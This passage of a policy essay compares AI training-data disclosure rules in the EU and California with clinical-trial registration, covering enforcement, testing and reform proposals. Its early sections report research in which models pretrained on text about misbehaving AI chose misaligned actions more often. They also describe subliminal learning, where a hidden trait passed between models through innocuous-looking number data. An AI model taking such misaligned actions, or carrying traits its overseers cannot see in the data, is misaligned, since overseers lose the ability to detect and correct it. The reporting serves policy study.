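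Later training reduced the differences between their models but did not remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one given extra text about well-behaved AI. The model given extra text about misbehaving AI behaved better than the ordinary one after this training, though it had behaved worse before. The researchers suggest that a model exposed to more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. Someone who knew only the pretraining data would have ranked these two models wrongly.

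Pretraining can also leave a difference that appears only later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text, about 1 percent of the amount the model had already been trained on. All six then had the same instruction tuning, which included training to refuse harmful requests, and afterwards scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions.

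The same preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32 points in the copy whose last text was ordinary web pages, and by 24 points in the copy trained on safety material. The safety material reduced the loss only if it came last, and the effect shrank almost to nothing when the 500 million tokens followed trillions of others. It might therefore be negligible in the largest commercial models, unless their developers also make the last batch of text larger.

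Suppressing knowledge after pretraining is also less durable than leaving it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method that scrambles a finished model's handling of hazardous biology. The method quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on harmless encyclopedia text, but the same training had no such effect on models pretrained on filtered data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls filtering the safer option for this reason.

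### Could a summary predict any of this?

Almost none of these differences would appear in the summaries the EU requires. The extra 1 percent of text on well-behaved AI raised the total from 550 billion tokens to about 555 billion, and both figures fall in the template's middle range. The summary would name the models that generated the extra text, but a reader could not infer that misaligned choices had fallen from 45 to 9 percent.

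The filtered and unfiltered biology models could have identical training data summaries, because the researchers replaced the deleted documents with others to keep the total the same. Only California's questions might reveal the filter. Neither California nor the EU asks developers which data they used last in training.

Size ranges are no better for predicting a classifier's errors. By the formula for animal pictures, a classifier trained on 10,000 photographs, 5 percent of them animals, would have an error rate of about 20 percent on animals. With 200,000 photographs and the same share of animals, the error rate would be about 5 percent. Both datasets fall in the EU's smallest size range for images, so even a developer who volunteered the percentage would not disclose enough to predict the error rate.

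Sometimes the full data would not be enough either. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a second model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. The second model sometimes picked up the obsession, even answering in cat puns. They called this subliminal learning and found it in several OpenAI models and an open model from Alibaba. Another team later found it in one of Google's open models.

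A person who read every line of that dataset would find only numbers. A summary might be slightly more useful in this case because it would name the model that generated them, though it would not mention the instruction about cats.

It is unclear how widely this happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that adjusts a finished model with little compute by training a small set of added numbers. If that is right, the problem may not affect pretraining. OpenAI does not disclose how it adjusts models for customers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether this explanation fits the OpenAI results.

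### Testing the model

Data composition matters most for what a model can do at all. A language model trained on no text about a subject can answer few questions about it, and a classifier may fail on a kind of image missing from its training data. Composition has much less effect on performance gaps between well-represented groups, where the cut-off, the labels or the difficulty of the cases may matter more. Testing the model on each group is a quicker and more reliable way to find these gaps than reading about its data. The Gender Shades audit of face software showed that such testing doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

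But a test can mislead if its reference answers are flawed. When Parikh and colleagues scored their model against outlines drawn by a program, the gap in its scores between younger and older women looked 40 percent larger than it did against the radiologists' outlines. Multiple-choice tests can also mislead because some answers are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46 percent on the standard test of hazardous biology just by picking the longest of four answers, so they had to remove the questions that a model could guess.

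Testers can also find gaps that do not exist. Lotfinia and colleagues randomly shuffled the race labels among their patients, so any remaining difference was due to chance. They then tested for a gap in false alarms, treating every X-ray as if it came from a different person. About half of the tests showed a "significant" gap. When they kept each patient's X-rays together, only about 5 percent did, the rate expected by chance.

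It also matters when a model is tested. A developer who tested the six models from Lu and colleagues after instruction tuning would have judged them interchangeable, and would have wrongly expected them to respond alike to the next stage of training. A company that buys a model to train it further could make the same mistake. It would benefit from a description of the last data the model was trained on, which Lu and colleagues want developers to report.

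Testers also need to know whether a model was trained on the test data. The models Lotfinia and colleagues examined included RAD-DINO, which came with a list of every image in its pretraining data. They matched file names and found 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images on the list. They repeated the analysis after removing RAD-DINO and another model with the same problem, and the main result held. They could check for this overlap because they had the file names, which the size ranges and dataset links in an EU summary do not provide.

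## How far does the trial record predict what training data rules will do?

The trial record is probably a good guide to whether AI developers will file their summaries and how much detail they will give. It is a weaker guide to what will happen to the data, because a developer can change a dataset much more easily than a sponsor can change who joins a trial. Also, many of the people with a strong reason to read the summaries want to be paid for their data or have it removed, rather than to make the dataset more balanced.

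### Comparing the two settings

| Feature | Clinical trials | AI training data | Effect on the forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The sponsor, hospitals, and patients who agree to join | One developer | Change is easier |
| How the data arrive | Hospitals recruit people one by one | Developers mostly copy existing material, then filter it | Change is faster |
| Reference population | Patients with the disease | None for general-purpose models | Less pressure for balance |
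| Who can check | The FDA, which receives the results; anyone can read the registry | Usually only the developer | Vaguer, less reliable descriptions |
| What a regulator can refuse | A grant, or a drug without enough evidence | A badly completed form | Less change in the data |
| Cost of disclosing | Mostly embarrassment | Lawsuits, and help for competitors | Less detail |
| Who wants to read it | Few doctors and patients | Copyright holders, journalists, privacy regulators | More pressure, mostly to remove or license material |

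The EU's powers look stronger than the table suggests. According to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their market access since August 2026. But the summary rule gives it no reason to use those powers against a provider that accurately describes a lopsided dataset.

California's enforcement is weaker. Shen and colleagues note that penalties under its Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties.

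Customers are unlikely to make up for weak regulators, because they have few alternatives. Shen and colleagues point out that developers mostly train on as much of the internet as possible. If Open Future is right that the large developers' lists of top websites would be nearly identical, publishing the lists would not help anyone choose between models.

### Predictions and how to test them

| Prediction from the trial record | What would support it | What would count against it | AI evidence so far |
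|---|---|---|---|
| Filing rises quickly once fines are possible, then stalls | Many required summaries still missing after August 2027 | Nearly every model has one | Strong for the rise, weak for the stall |
| Detail lags behind filing | Later summaries are as vague as the first | Grades rise with each round | Some |
| The most contested fields stay the vaguest | Providers complete the size and date fields but name no websites | Large developers publish their domain lists | Some |
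| Developers rearrange data around the form's thresholds | Providers report less crawling of their own and more data from unnamed suppliers | Categories stay stable, or providers explain the changes | None |
| Composition moves little unless a rule sets a target or a gatekeeper can refuse | Languages that the EU template singles out improve no faster than others | They improve faster, and developers credit the template | None |

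Filing has followed the trial pattern closely. The filing rate was 63 percent in the AI Accountability Lab's latest count, and sponsors eventually posted results for 64 percent of due trials. The backlog also looks similar to the one for trials. Anthropic has filed for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, but the lab could not find summaries for Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries, though the documents it publishes for whole model families may cover some of these. August 2027 will be a better test, because developers must then file for models they released before the rule began.

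There is less evidence on detail. OpenAI's summaries for its GPT models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra all have grades of C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. But OpenAI may have written several of them at about the same time, so they are a poor measure of progress. The European Commission's update requirement will provide a better one, because researchers will be able to compare successive summaries of the same model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that trains a model on more data should update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a significant difference.

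On the contested fields, the AI Accountability Lab found in August that no summary mentioned any data source then at issue in a lawsuit over AI training. Fear of litigation may not be the only reason, because listing websites also takes more work than ticking a box. Whether companies name their crawlers is a fairer test, since giving the name takes one word and site owners need it to block the crawler. OpenAI and Anthropic named theirs but Mistral did not, so the evidence is mixed.

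The prediction about thresholds comes from pollution reporting, where plants cut their reported releases by reclassifying them. To stay under the EU template's 3 percent threshold for naming a public dataset, a provider could count a 5 percent dataset as two datasets of 2.5 percent each. It could also buy web text from a supplier whose dataset is not publicly known instead of crawling the web itself. Nobody has shown that any developer has done either.

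Researchers can't use the summaries to test the prediction about composition, because the summaries don't include shares of the data. They could instead test models in several languages over time. The template draws particular attention to the EU's official languages, so if it pushes developers to fill gaps, models should improve faster in Estonian or Latvian than in Armenian or Georgian, which also have few speakers. Armenian and Georgian would serve as the comparison group that the 1993 NIH law never had, though an imperfect one, since European governments also pay for language data.

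Food labeling also suggests that developers will over-report what their data contains. Shen and colleagues report that after US law required labels to list sesame, more products listed it, because companies run less risk by over-reporting an allergen than by missing one. Developers can protect themselves in the same way by stating that their data "may include" copyrighted and personal material, which is hard to prove false and tells readers almost nothing. OpenAI and Google have already done so in California.

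### The case against the comparison

Critics of the comparison can point first to speed. Suppose that 1 percent of a dataset is in some language and the developer wants 5 percent. It can leave the collection alone and show the model each document in that language several times:

(0.05 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 5.2 times

A programmer can make that change in an afternoon. A sponsor with 10 participants from a group in a trial of 1,000 would have to recruit about 42 more to reach 5 percent. If recruitment is the main obstacle in trials, the slow progress there is weak evidence of how fast AI data could change.

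But repeated text usually teaches a model less than new text does, so repetition can change a dataset's proportions without teaching the model much. In a trial, counting the same 10 patients five times would add no evidence about a drug. Shen and colleagues note that giving more weight to minority examples can still reduce a model's bias, even if the dataset is lopsided. They conclude that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer's ability to change the mix quickly also matters only if the developer has a reason to do so.

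Copyright holders might have a stronger motive than patients to check disclosures. Few patients ever looked up who was in a trial, while a publisher may have millions of dollars at stake in whether a developer used its articles. This is the best reason to expect disclosure to have more effect in AI than in medicine, and I expect developers would respond by deleting data and buying licences. But the resulting data could be less balanced. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that licensing happens mainly between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders, and cannot reach most of the content that models learn from. More licensing would therefore favour big publishers, which probably publish mostly in widely spoken languages.

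The European Commission designed the training data summary mainly to help people enforce their rights, not to make datasets representative. If publishers can use it to defend their rights, it would be unfair to call it a failure because the share of Estonian text stays the same. But the summary's purpose also supports the prediction that dataset composition will change little. The 1993 NIH law did aim at inclusion, and its effect on enrolment is still hard to find.

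### Secrecy

Publishers' motives may count for little if they cannot find out what a developer used. *Like Company v Google* shows the difficulty. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) describes it as the first generative AI copyright case to reach the EU's top court. Like Company, a publisher whose case came from a Hungarian court, complained about Google's Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court whose opinions do not bind it, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*), so he considered the questions about training hypothetical. But he accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' questions. Publishers can see that kind of use for themselves by using the chatbot.

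A list of crawled websites might have given Like Company the evidence it lacked. As of August, Google's summaries did not name any sites. The models in the dispute probably predate August 2025, and if so, Google has until August 2027 to publish summaries for them.

A publisher cannot prove that a chatbot was trained on an article by showing that it recites the article word for word. Shen and colleagues cite research by Liu and others showing that language models can complete a passage exactly without having trained on it, by joining fragments from elsewhere. The publisher also cannot rule out that the article was used in training if the chatbot fails to reproduce it.

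Trials are much easier to check than training data, because hospitals keep records of their patients and the FDA can inspect them. Food labels are easier still, since anyone with a laboratory can test the food, yet checking has failed there too. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. According to Shen and colleagues, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Regulators seem unlikely to do better with training data, which can run to trillions of tokens that only the developer can see.

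### Proposals for better rules

The rules that worked in medicine had a measurable target, an outsider who could check it, and something serious at stake. Most proposals for AI data have only one or two of these.

| Proposal | Measurable target | Outside check | Serious consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sizes and weighted lists of websites | No | Partial | EU fines |
| A random sample for auditors | No | Yes | Depends on the law |
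| An EU register of opt-outs | Yes, listed sites stay out | Difficult | Copyright claims |
| Collective payment to creators | No | Needed only if payment depends on use | A charge on developers |
| Tests of the model by group or language | Yes, if a rule sets a minimum score | Yes | None at present |
| Conditions for approval | Yes | Yes, by the regulator | No sale |

Before the EU settled its template, Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation proposed a stricter one. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) describes its main features: precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, technical detail on filtering, and a weighted list of the top websites for each type of data. The official template instead requires a list that is "representative" across types, without defining how to compare them. If a developer copied 900 text sites and 100 video sites and ranked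 them all by file size, the video sites could fill all 100 places in the top 10 percent. Listing the top 10 percent of each type separately would name 90 text sites and 10 video sites.

Maynard makes a similar complaint about size in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, noting that SmolLM3, a small open model, falls in the same top range for text as GPT-5.5. He expects growing pressure for finer ranges or actual figures. Blankvoort and colleagues want more structured questions and suggest testing the fields with their intended users.

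Not all developers oppose more detail. A post on Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* praised the stricter template, although its writer had contributed to the template, and Hugging Face later filed one of the better summaries. Requiring exact figures would force developers to count and make gaps visible, which may prompt some of them to act. But trial sponsors have had to count participants for years and enrolment has changed slowly, so I expect numeric fields would improve the paperwork far more than the data.

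**Access for auditors.** Shen and colleagues argue that judging whether training data are representative requires a large random sample or the whole dataset. The sample need not be large by AI standards. If 1 percent of documents are in Polish, a random sample of 10,000 will usually put the share between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. Rarer languages require larger samples. If one document in 10,000 is in Maltese, a sample of 10,000 will contain no Maltese about 37 percent of the time, while a sample of a million should contain about 100 Maltese documents.

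It is harder to ensure that the sample comes from the real training data. An auditor can test whether a model seems familiar with the sampled documents, but can hardly detect a source that the developer left out. Shen and colleagues suggest research on cryptographic methods, in which a developer would commit to a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove that it trained on nothing else. These methods are not ready for the largest models. Courts can sometimes force access instead, and in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* a US court let copyright owners inspect training data. An inspector who searches only for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations.

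Officials are concentrating on copyright. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to urge new rules protecting creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, 2026). In September the Commission opened a consultation that covers the use of copyrighted material in AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). In its response, *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons asks for an EU register of opt-outs and for best practices on filling in the training data template. On a technology industry blog, Wham warns against compulsory opt-out mechanisms that he considers flawed, and prefers international standards (*Copyright & AI*, 2026).

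A register would probably change datasets more than a longer form would, because it would give developers a clear instruction about each site. The Apertus team deleted text based on much messier signals. But the change would come from removing data, and since reputable news sites opt out more often than misinformation sites, the remaining data might be worse.

Open Future proposes a collective payment to creators instead of individual licences. This could make developers more open if it reduced the risk of lawsuits, but it could also leave publishers with less reason to read the summaries. If the money were divided according to use, somebody would have to measure the mix of training data, and developers would have a financial reason to keep accurate records.

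Testing the finished model avoids much of the secrecy problem, and the face-recognition audits showed that such tests can put pressure on companies. The Commission could run these tests, but it would need a standard, such as a minimum score in each official EU language, and a legal basis for penalising a model that fell short. Developers might respond by training for the test or by claiming to support fewer languages.

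Approval conditions come closest to the paediatric rules that worked, because the regulator specifies the evidence and the company cannot sell its product without it. The FDA already works this way with AI medical devices. Such a condition would be far harder to write for general-purpose models, which have no fixed group of users, and it could delay useful products.

Article 10 of the AI Act will partly test how much a standard for the data can achieve, because it does not apply to hiring tools launched before December 2027. If standards change data and rules that only require a description do not, tools launched after the deadline should have more representative training data than those launched just before it. Researchers would need access to both sets of data to compare them. Companies with poor data may also hurry to launch early, which would exaggerate the difference.
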